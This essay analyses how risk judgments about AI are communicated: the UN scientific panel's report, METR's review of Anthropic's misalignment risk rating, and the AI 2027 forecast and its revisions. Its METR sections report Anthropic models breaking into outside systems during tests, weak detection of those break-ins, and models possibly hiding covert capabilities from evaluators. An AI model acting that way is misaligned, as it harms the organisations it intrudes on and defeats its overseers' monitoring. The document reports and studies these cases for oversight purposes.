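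The panel had been less decisive than Guterres. It described an "evidence dilemma", in which governments must either act on insufficient evidence or wait until it may be too late. Ressa told reporters that policy fails both when it waits for evidence and when it acts without it. Guterres repeated only the warning against waiting. He may well be right, but that depends on whether delay would do more harm than acting too early, and the panel did not compare the two. Its report also has a section on questions it could not answer confidently, including the effects of AI on jobs and on the economy as a whole.

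Reporters wanted the panel to do more than present facts. Gabriel Elizondo of Al Jazeera asked why it had not recommended an international body to examine new models before release. The question was timely because the US government had lifted its order against Anthropic the night before. A reporter for the news agency AFP compared the panel with the IPCC, which had spent its early years explaining climate science to governments, and said "it didn't work".

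Bengio answered that recommendations would make the panel's work "very politicized" and damage its ability to supply evidence. He said that mixing truth with preferences, such as values and wishes, distorts the truth, and gave the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries as an example. He said governments would decide what they wanted at the Global Dialogue. Ressa added that the report was usable "in Washington and Beijing and Manila" because it did not prescribe.

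The argument is good, but the chairs had trouble sticking to it. Asked about urgency, Ressa listed independent testing of AI models, national and regional safety institutes, and incident reporting. Bengio replied "I didn't say it, but yeah" when a Reuters reporter suggested that poorer countries would need some kind of broader initiative.

The panel had the same trouble in the text of its report. It wrote that agentic AI "demands action" and called the move from moderating content to regulating the design of systems the "most urgent governance shift required". It also described a UN-based platform as a "promising option" for talks between AI developers, governments and scientists. Calling one reform the most urgent ranks policies, which requires a view of what matters most as well as evidence about AI, so the sentence mixes truth with preferences by Bengio's own distinction.

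So a journalist could reasonably take the report as a call to act. The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel* (2026) gave the report's conclusion as "the moment to act is now" and said in its headline that the window for governing AI was closing. The panel had written that the window "remains open", but also that it might be too late by the time the evidence exists, and "closing" is a fair way to combine the two statements.

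### What the critics said

A week after the launch, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden published the most detailed criticism. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue that the panel has not shown that it is independent. The panel names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gives no amounts or conditions, and it publishes no declarations of its members' interests. They say these omissions are not evidence of capture. Dignum has some standing on the subject because she served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

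The panel is supposed to document disagreements, but Tucker and colleagues also complain that it smoothed them over and used no calibrated language for confidence and uncertainty. They are right about the language. The intelligence agencies explained in 2007 that "may" meant they could not estimate a likelihood. The panel wrote that poor risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" without explaining whether it meant the same or something stronger.

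They are mostly right about disagreement, though the panel did report that economists' forecasts differ by a factor of ten. They misquote the disclaimer as "no member endorses every point". The panel wrote that no member is expected to endorse every point, so all 40 still could.

Tucker and colleagues also object that the report puts frontier AI and catastrophic risk first and gives little attention to the everyday harms of existing systems. This criticism fits the press release better than the report. The panel summarizes its evidence under eight headings, five of which cover neglected languages, unequal capacity, the conditions that make AI useful, false information and human rights. Bengio's statement would lead readers to expect a different report.

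Salvaggio, a researcher at Cambridge, has a more basic objection to the panel's language. In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as one that pursues "human-defined objectives". The panel defines AI systems as ones that "perceive, learn and act", and does not mention people. In Salvaggio's view, a phrase such as "lying and cheating" presents the result of a company's training decisions as the behavior of an independent creature. This matters for the finding about control, because if an agent that ignores instructions is a faulty product, the obvious question is what its maker did wrong. Salvaggio overstates the case when he says that the people responsible are effectively absent from the report, since the panel complains that assurance of safety largely depends on "developer goodwill". But none of the summary's sentences on control mentions a developer.

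Some critics wanted a different headline. The Manushya Foundation, a civil society group, called on the panel to make the ownership and business model of the big technology companies its central finding, which it thought the panel's own data already supported. Ressa's second headline, about the concentration of power, partly matched this but did not blame a business model.

### How governments received it

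The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* reports that the Assembly adopted the panel's founding resolution by consensus. The United States could have demanded a vote but didn't. At the same meeting, its representative demanded a vote on another text, about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, and cast the only vote against it.

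The United States began objecting a month later. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* reports that it spoke out at the Security Council the day before the UN launched the Global Dialogue in September 2025. In February 2026 it insisted on a recorded vote on the panel's members and lost by 117 to 2. Only Paraguay voted with it, while its allies in Europe and Asia voted with Russia and China. Ukraine, which abstained along with Tunisia, objected to the Russian member's ties to state institutions. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that Lauren Lovelace of the US mission called the panel "a significant overreach" and said that governing AI was "not a matter for the U.N. to dictate".

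That month Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, also objected to the tone, complaining in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) that forums such as the Global Dialogue "maintain a general atmosphere of fear". By June the US position had softened slightly. A State Department official still opposed global standards but saw value in coordinating on "real-world harms", according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026).

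All of this happened before the report came out, so its wording can't have been the cause. The United States objected mainly to the UN having any role. Still, the panel needed its work to be usable in Washington and had been told what Washington disliked, yet its chairs launched the report with talk of catastrophe and risks to the species.

The Global Dialogue met in Geneva on July 6 and 7, and the United States took part at a working level. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, report that White House adviser Katie Strickland spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty, not about the panel's findings. They write that the European Union's representative asked for trustworthy scientific evidence from an independent source and warned governments not to compete by lowering their standards.

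Most governments cared more about what the report said on capacity-building, meaning help for countries that lack the computers, skills and institutions to use AI. In the consultations before the meeting, governments were the only group to put this first, while most other groups put safety first. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* lists the themes that recurred in Geneva, among them the AI divide, infrastructure, human rights and the protection of children. The summary also stresses that countries need the capacity to shape AI as well as access to it, which is nearly the wording of one of the panel's headings. But developing countries had already asked for this when the Assembly created the panel, so the report may only have confirmed their view.

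The panel had some influence on the discussion of safety. Tanner and colleagues summarize a private meeting of specialists on July 23, where some participants said the report had given the UN a diagnosis that covered safety and security as well as capacity-building. Others found the Geneva talks abstract. The dialogue will resume in New York in May 2027, informed by the panel's first full annual report.

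## METR's review of Anthropic's claim that misalignment risk was low

In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment as low. Two months later, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, the nonprofit that produced the time-horizon figures, assessed that rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed with it as their best guess, but called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". An accurate headline could have been reassuring or alarming, depending on which of these judgments it reported.

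Three named people wrote the review about one company's argument, so they did not have to negotiate the wording with agencies or governments. That makes it different from consensus estimates such as the Iran estimate and the UN panel's report.

### What Anthropic claimed

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is 186 pages long and covers events up to July 15. It deals with three dangers: misaligned models, models that automate AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. The models it covers include Model 2, which was unreleased and somewhat more capable than Anthropic's top-of-the-line Mythos 5.

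Anthropic used a more technical definition of misalignment than the usual one, in which an AI system pursues something its makers did not intend. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes and discusses Anthropic's definition in *Anthropic Risk Report*. It applies to a single computation inside a model. The computation is misaligned if it can affect what the model does and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's "constitution", Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave. A model that schemes silently and then gives a harmless answer is therefore misaligned, but one that writes sloppy code by mistake is not.

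Mowshowitz liked the definition but thought Anthropic's account of the danger was too narrow, because it concentrated on AI that does harm on purpose. He thought most of the damage OpenAI's agents did in July was incidental to their goals, and he would still call it misalignment in a high-stakes setting. As with enrichment in 2007, a reader who gave the key term its everyday meaning would think the judgment covered more than it did. Anthropic did at least explain its terms in a separate section before the argument.

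The rating also applies only to catastrophic harm. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic (2026) described four cases in which its models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during tests, and judged the behavior misaligned. These incidents are consistent with a low risk of catastrophe, but they might surprise someone who saw only the word "low".

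By "risk" Anthropic meant expected harm, which combines how likely something is with how bad it would be. According to Mowshowitz, it split the risk from each kind of misalignment into three factors:

risk = probability that the misalignment occurs × expected harm if it does × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

The argument for a low total rests on eight claims. They are paraphrased here and sorted by what each one mainly depends on.

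| Anthropic's claim | Depends mainly on |
|---|---|
| 1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | What the models can do |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | How well aligned they are |
| 3. Unknown, severe misalignment across a broad range of situations is very unlikely | How well aligned they are |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown, severe misalignment in narrower situations is low | How well aligned they are |
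| 5. Safeguards would probably limit catastrophic harm from known misalignment and from the narrower unknown kind | Safeguards |
| 6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to limit catastrophic harm from the broad unknown kind | Safeguards |
| 7. Anthropic has considered the right threats | Anthropic's own analysis |
| 8. Risk from misalignment that someone engineers deliberately is low | Protection against tampering |

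The evidence for the first claim was that models did badly on tests of whether they can reason without writing their reasoning down, leave things out of what they do write, and hide their actions. Mowshowitz thought the claim was probably true but pointed out that a model with strong covert abilities might also recognize a test and hide those abilities. Anthropic listed this among the report's limitations, along with the possibility that capabilities and tendencies change suddenly as models grow.

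Anthropic called the risk "very low" in February. By Mowshowitz's account, its argument still supported that rating in August, but the company chose "low" because it had become less certain. Lower confidence, though distinct from higher likelihood, is a reasonable ground for raising a rating of expected harm, because a small chance that the whole argument is wrong can add more expected harm than everything the argument covers. Mowshowitz also noticed that the eighth claim rates one part of the risk "low", so the total couldn't be "very low" anyway.

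### What METR's reviewers concluded

METR had reviewed Anthropic's risk reports several times before. Jurkovic and colleagues called this review "relatively lightweight" and worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained material missing from the public one. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR made small changes after Anthropic's comments but kept all its conclusions.

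The reviewers reached four main conclusions:

- Their best guess was that the risk had been low, as Anthropic said.
- They thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training.
- Anthropic's report did not come close to ruling out misalignment with confidence.
- They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

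The first and third conclusions are compatible, because the first is about likelihood and the third is about confidence. The fourth conclusion weakens Anthropic's argument more. If Anthropic's methods would probably have produced a rating of "low" even at a higher level of risk, the rating by itself is weak evidence that the risk was low.

METR had already accepted one of Anthropic's conclusions while rejecting the argument for it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February claim that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR wrote that it would "likely disagree" if it had to rely on Anthropic's evidence alone. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating research in any key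 field.

A skeptic could suspect that METR criticizes the reasoning but always approves the conclusion. A month before the October review, Gyges (2026) answered "No" to the question in the title *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR had too few staff, that Anthropic could revoke whatever authority it gave METR, and that the two organizations were too close. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees.

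The veto supports Gyges's point about authority. METR's agreement that the risk was low doesn't show much about its independence, because an honest reviewer would also have agreed if the risk was low. The criticisms are better evidence of independence, because a reviewer who wanted to please Anthropic would hardly have written that its report was far from adequate less than a week before the company filed to sell shares to the public.

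### Which headline people used

Few people seem to have used either METR's agreement or its criticism. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, covered the review a week later under the heading "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low", which accurately reports both. The heading omits the reason the risk is low, limited capabilities, as almost any heading of that length would. There is no documented case of a newspaper or a government quoting only the agreement or only the criticism, or of Anthropic advertising the agreement without the criticism.

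The press had paid more attention to Anthropic's own report in August, which could also be accurately headlined in two ways, because the risk was low but higher than before. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) put the increase in the headline and reported immediately below that the risks of the most serious harms were still low.

The OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, was less careful. It stated that Anthropic was holding back Model 2 because of concerns about misalignment and cybersecurity. Mowshowitz had worked through the report and could still only guess at the reason. He suggested that the model might be dangerous, or that Anthropic might have specialized it for internal tasks.

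The closest parallel to 2007 is that the rating drew attention away from Anthropic's other disclosures. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, most coverage led with the misalignment rating, but the most serious disclosure was in the section on chemical and biological weapons. There, Anthropic reported that for eleven months its filters against bioweapons had not covered its contractors' conversations. A gap that had existed for nearly a year is arguably bigger news than a change from "very low" to "low". But a rating is easy to compare with the previous one, and most outlets led with it, much as reporters in 2007 chose the reversal over the centrifuges.

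In November METR reviewed another section of the same report. In the opening sentence of its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but adds that the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Putting both findings in one sentence makes it a little harder to quote only the reassuring one. Readers may still drop the other, as they did with the second half of the Iran estimate's first sentence, which said that Tehran was keeping its options open.

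### When a reason runs out

The reason METR gave matters more for the future than the rating does. Suppose two companies both have low risk, and measure expected harm as a fraction of a full catastrophe. The numbers are invented:

- Company A has poorly aligned models and weak safeguards, but its models can't do much. Its risk is 0.2 × 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0001.
- Company B has capable models that are well aligned and closely guarded. Its risk is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001.

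Both companies could truthfully publish the same rating. If A's next models are as capable as B's and nothing else about A changes, A's risk becomes 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.01, a hundred times what it was. On METR's reading, Anthropic in July 2026 was more like A than its own report suggested, although METR gave no such numbers.

The capabilities were also growing quickly. METR later reported a doubling time of 3.6 months for time horizons on software tasks. At that rate, time horizons would have grown by a factor of about 1.8 between July 15, the date the rating describes, and October 20, when the review appeared. The risk may not have grown that fast, because skill at long software tasks differs from the ability to cause a catastrophe or hide misconduct. Still, anyone who quoted "METR agrees the risk is low" in October as a description of the risk at that time would have been relying on a reason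 that had probably weakened since July.

Safeguards can also fail as models improve, since monitoring that catches one model may miss another that is better at hiding what it does. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic acknowledged that if the models did have strong covert capabilities, many of its other claims would also fail. A low risk rating that depends on safeguards can therefore remain valid as models become more capable, but only if someone has tested those safeguards against models at least that capable.

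In 2007 the intelligence agencies described nearly the opposite situation. Iran had the capacity to build a bomb eventually, and only a reversible decision by its leaders could keep it from doing so. METR's reviewers thought Anthropic's models lacked the relevant capacity, and were much less sure what the models would do if they had it.

The agencies' dates for enriched uranium match METR's reasoning more closely, since Iran could not yet make enough for a weapon and the agencies estimated when it would be able to. Anthropic limited its misalignment rating to the models it had in July. Mowshowitz wished the company had also projected the risk from future models and explained what it would need to do about that risk. With a range of dates, even a wide one, readers would have known how long they could keep repeating the rating.

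An earlier review relied on a different reason, which also weakened. In March 2026 METR (2026) agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", partly because the model had been in use for weeks without a major incident. In August Anthropic discovered that an early version of the model had broken into a real outside system during a test in January. The break-in happened before those weeks of use, so METR's statement about them remains true. But Anthropic didn't notice the break-in for about seven months, so a few weeks without a known major incident are less reassuring than they seemed in March.

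### Evidence the public can't see

How Anthropic found that incident is also evidence about its monitoring. In July the company searched about 141,000 test transcripts in which it believed its models could have reached the internet, and found three break-ins. The search missed the set of transcripts that contained this incident, which Anthropic found only while collecting material for METR. After finding it, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Mowshowitz asked how Anthropic could be sure of noticing the next incident when it had overlooked the first three until events at OpenAI prompted it to look.

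METR's reviewers also saw examples in Anthropic's internal report that the company left out of the public version. These led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers therefore know that the missing examples make the monitoring look weaker, but not how much weaker. The American public learned even less about what was left out of the 2002 white paper on Iraq.

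Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defends secrecy on the grounds that some of the information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Instead of making the information public, the company lets evaluators see it and publish their conclusions with whatever evidence they can. From October 15, it gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's and gave up its veto over what they publish, though it can still require redactions in narrow categories. Jurkovic and colleagues started too early to benefit from these changes.

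Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity a few weeks before the review, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that if evaluators publish only an overall judgment, outsiders can't tell whether they investigated well, and a company could get away with choosing friendly evaluators. She offered METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in, which she had helped write, as a better model because a careful reader could interpret the evidence about as well as she could. Outsiders can't do that with the withheld examples or with the secret text of the Iran estimate.

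METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed four developers, could state that, apart from exceptions it noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. METR's later *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on far more of the company's data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. It also reported that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to put it together. Outside experts might have helped choose between those interpretations if they could have seen the evidence.

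## The AI 2027 forecast and its revisions

Reporters led with Anthropic's move from "very low" to "low" because it was a change. Revisions by a small group of forecasters drew the same kind of coverage on a larger scale. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail a scenario in which AI overtakes people during 2027. The following winter, newspapers reported that the lead author had moved the predicted destruction of humanity to a later date, and a critic wrote that the United States had built its policy on a fantasy. In November 2026 the group announced that the decisive step would probably come in 2027 after all.

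Five people wrote *AI 2027*: Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who founded the nonprofit AI Futures Project to produce it; the forecaster Eli Lifland; Thomas Larsen; Romeo Dean; and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it more engaging. More than 100 people gave them feedback. The report is not a consensus estimate, because no institution approved the wording and the five did not agree on the dates.

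### What the scenario claimed

*Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander's launch post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, summarizes the scenario. AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In 2027 they become good enough at programming to speed up AI research, which produces better agents that speed it up further. In this "intelligence explosion", AI passes the human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, by early 2028. China steals the leading American model, and both countries cut corners on safety. The scenario has two endings, and in the worse one AI kills everyone by mid-2030.

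None of the five thought this was more likely than not to happen so soon. Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence (AGI), the date by which he gave it a 50 percent chance of arriving, was 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. Alexander wrote that the rest of the team, himself included, had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. The group uses AGI to mean AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks.

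AI 2027 sets its story in 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought that was the most likely single year for AGI, the mode of his forecast. The mode can fall well before the median when a forecast has a long tail of later dates. Suppose someone gives AGI an 8 percent chance of arriving in 2026, 20 percent in 2027, 15 percent in 2028 and 12 percent in 2029, and spreads the other 45 percent thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the chance of AGI by the end of that year is only 28 percent, and the median is 2029. This person could honestly call a scenario "2027" while thinking AGI more than twice as likely to arrive after 2027 as by the end of it.

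Alexander's second reason for keeping the date was that "it would be annoying to change". Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing.

The details made the whole story even less likely. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland explained that the authors chose what seemed most likely on the big questions, then had to fill in specifics they knew were improbable. He recalled giving perhaps a 10 or 20 percent chance to the particular goals that the AIs in the story adopt.

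Readers could easily miss all this. *AI 2027* introduced its scenario as a "best guess" and put a year in the title. Its first footnote, as quoted in a comment on *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, described the authors' medians as "somewhat longer" but gave no dates. Like the definition of "nuclear weapons program" in 2007, the qualification was disclosed where few people look. *My AI predictions for 2027* pictured its writer at Christmas 2027, "sipping eggnog and gloating". One of the scenario's authors replied that if his point was that timelines were longer than 2027, "we actually all agree on that". On November 22, 2025, the authors finally added a note to the introduction explaining that 2027 had been their mode.

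### How the dates moved

By then their medians were moving later. The table gives the revisions by the two authors who published theirs most regularly.

| Date | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
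| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028, previously late 2029 | Earlier by a similar amount |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | Later than Kokotajlo's |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 | Probably in 2027 |

The first four rows come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The milestones change after those rows, so the dates can't be compared directly down the column. An automated coder is AI so useful that a company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. A superhuman AI researcher is AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

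Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo pushed back his median forecast for AGI by about two and a half years, and Lifland pushed his back by about three and a half. Lifland attributed his changes partly to corrections in the group's model and to early results from a new one. Both men had previously made much bigger changes toward earlier dates. Kokotajlo's median, for example, went from roughly 2070 in 2018 to 2027 by the end of 2022.

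Careful forecasters should be expected to revise their dates in both directions. A forecaster who knew that next year's evidence would push the date later should move it later now, so the direction of the next revision should be hard to predict. The AI Futures Project made this point when its dates began to move earlier again, subtitling its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!"

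### "Delays timeline"

Newspapers reported the later dates in January 2026. The Guardian's story, which the Irish Examiner reprinted as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, said that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". It gave the early 2030s, instead of 2027, as the likely date for AI that can program on its own, and 2034 for superintelligence. It also quoted Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report, as saying that many people had pushed their timelines back as they realized how uneven AI's performance was.

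The Guardian compared the mode of the old forecast with a new model's output. The default dates on the group's website also reflected Lifland's assumptions, not Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder was late 2029. Readers of the story would have thought he had moved his dates by up to seven years.

Inc. misreported the original forecast in *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), which said Kokotajlo had predicted that the world would end in April 2027. Even in the scenario's worse ending, humans survive until 2030. Inc. also attributed the 2034 date to him.

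In their reply, the authors listed errors made by outlets including the Washington Post, the Independent and the Daily Mirror. They objected that the Guardian, Inc. and the Mirror had implied the authors were confident about 2027. The objection is a little unfair to the Guardian, which had called 2027 a "most likely" guess and noted that some of the team expected later dates. The authors also admitted that they had not reported their old medians or their new mode "very prominently", and changed the website to show Kokotajlo's assumptions first.

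An honest update makes news because it is a change, so readers learn its direction but can easily miss its size and starting point. The January stories mostly fit this pattern. They all got the direction right, and the authors complained about how the stories handled the size and starting point. The Guardian and The Independent did give some sense of the starting point, since both quoted Kokotajlo as saying that the group had expected later dates than 2027 even at publication, and that its timelines were now "a bit longer still". But the remark did not include the old median, so even a careful reader could not work out how far he had moved.

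A commenter on the authors' reply suggested a consistent vocabulary for likelihood, like the scale American intelligence agencies use. That would hardly have helped, since the forecasters were already using numbers and the journalists had compared two different kinds of number.

### Critics and the White House

The later dates mattered in Washington because officials had paid attention to the original forecast. Vice President JD Vance had read *AI 2027*, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), and the Guardian thought he was alluding to it when he discussed the AI race with China in May 2025. The critic quoted in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* complained that the thriller about China overwhelmed the argument about safety. If Vance mainly took away the race, then both the race and the year in the title displaced the scenario's intended message.

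The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus used the postponement to argue, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, that the United States had built its AI policy, and much of its economy, around an idea with no sound analysis behind it. He reported that Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House policy adviser, was angry that he "was sold a bill of goods". The quoted words are Marcus's, but his report is the clearest sign that someone in government took the revision as evidence against the warning.

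Marcus had criticized the scenario from the start, writing that events were vastly more likely to go some other way than exactly as described. The authors would have agreed. His complaint that policymakers heard too little dissent is a stronger criticism. But he went on to state flatly that AGI would not arrive during President Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Kokotajlo had moved his median forecast to about 2030 with "lots of uncertainty", which left a substantial chance of an earlier date.

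Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reported in August 2025 that David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, had declared the "Doomer narratives" wrong. This was months before the January headlines, so he can't have been reacting to them. His argument, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), was that a rapid takeoff should have left one company far ahead, but the leading models had similar scores and kept overtaking one another. He was arguing from how AI had developed, so a correction about modes and medians would not have answered him.

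### The forecast against events

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that progress on measurable quantities was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. The scenario's takeoff ran from January to December 2027, or from 21 to 32 months after publication. At 65 percent of the pace, those intervals become

21 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 32 months and 32 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 49 months,

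which puts the takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029. That is a delay of about one to one and a half years, and much less dramatic than the January headlines. (The authors expected some further delay from slower growth in computing power and staff.) By July they had raised the 65 percent to about 75.

The 65 percent average hid large differences. A critic in Second Thoughts pointed out that "uplift", the amount by which AI speeds up AI research, was at only 17 percent of the predicted level, and that benchmark scores and data center construction accounted for much of the average. This was a serious objection because the whole scenario depends on uplift. One of the scenario's authors answered that AI companies' revenue had since passed the prediction. That is evidence that customers find the models useful, but it does not show that the models speed up research.

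In October, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts by various groups. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but were still too slow, and only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, by a little. For instance:

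- Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026. The companies reached $100 billion by July.
- Todd himself expected AI to score 32 percent on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026. It scored 94 percent by September.
- In a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, the median date for AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians may take several years to validate the result formally.

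*AI 2027* proved to be one of the most accurate forecasts. It predicted that the largest AI company would have annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, and Anthropic had about $65 billion. Todd put overall progress at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace, though he took that figure from the authors' own grading. While critics were citing the postponement as proof that the group had exaggerated, most other forecasters were further off because they had underestimated progress.

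Todd's scores do not settle when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* pointed out that people can expect the same benchmark results and still disagree about AGI, because they disagree about what benchmarks measure. Todd also noted that, as most forecasters had expected, AI had not yet had large effects on GDP or employment.

### The reversal of November 2026

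In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had hardly changed and that they felt somewhat more confident in them. On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved the dates sharply in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all now thought that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial, deliberate slowdown in development. They gave AGI a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028. Lifland's median for AGI had been 2035 in January, so his forecast had probably moved much further in ten months than in the postponement that made the news.

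Their main evidence was METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which the company had redacted much of the most informative material. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast as before since October 2025, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. The part due to AI is then roughly

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7,

or 1.7 times the historical pace. By the group's reckoning, that put AI's contribution to research five months ahead of the scenario. In February, uplift had been the measure furthest behind.

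Even with Kokotajlo's assumptions, the most aggressive in the group, the group's own model had put the chance of such an acceleration by November at less than 4 percent. The authors looked for the model's mistake but reached no firm conclusion. They also tried several simpler methods. One extrapolation pointed to July or September 2027, and another, based on how much researchers say AI helps them, pointed to mid-2028.

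METR's estimate is weak support for so large a change. Its figure of 1.9 could be from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how hard the test questions were. At 1.1, the same calculation gives an AI contribution of only 1.08, which is almost no acceleration. The 80 percent is explicitly a guess. Outsiders also can't check why METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the explanation, because that evidence is redacted.

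These caveats reached at least some readers. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese article whose title means roughly "Former OpenAI researcher changes his tune", also led with the change, and reported that Kokotajlo felt fear, sadness and anger. But it included his previous forecast of even odds before 2029, the range from 1.1 to 2.9, METR's admission that it was guessing, and the redactions. Unlike in January, the forecasters had put the old number near the top of their announcement, in the paragraph before the new one. This made the old number easy for the article's writer to find, though one article can't show that the placement improved the coverage.

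The group was less careful in its own headline for the November update, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". "After all" suggests that *AI 2027* had predicted this, a reading the authors had spent January correcting. The title also omits the condition that nobody slows development, although the authors call in the same post for a pause or a substantial slowdown. If companies and governments take that advice, 2027 may well pass without a superhuman AI researcher, and anyone who remembers only the title will count the forecast as wrong.

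## How readers take hedged judgments, and what drafters can do

The AI 2027 forecasters published dates and percentages, and reporters still misjudged how far the forecasts had moved. Intelligence agencies have mostly used words such as "likely", and psychologists have measured how people interpret such words. Their results help explain some misreadings of the Iran estimate, but not the main one, which was about what "nuclear weapons program" covered.

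### "Serious possibility"

In March 1951 the US intelligence agencies wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia by Soviet satellite states that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a few days later the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him what odds that meant. Kent, who sat on the board that had agreed to the wording, said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. The official was startled, because he and his staff had thought it meant much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20 percent to 80 percent. The drafters of any consensus estimate can similarly agree on a phrase while disagreeing about the probability it expresses.

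Ten years later, a similar phrase misled President John F. Kennedy. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, the Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the plan about a 30 percent chance of working, but wrote to him that it had "a fair chance of success". The officer who wrote this thought people would take it to mean "not too good", according to Friedman, Baker and colleagues, but Kennedy thought the odds were favorable.

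Kent's solution was a scale of five terms, each with a number. Colleagues he called the "poets" thought this gave language a false precision, and he gave up hope of printing the scale in every estimate. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* describes a survey that supported Kent's worry. People generally agreed on what "probable" and a few equivalents meant, but disagreed widely about other expressions.

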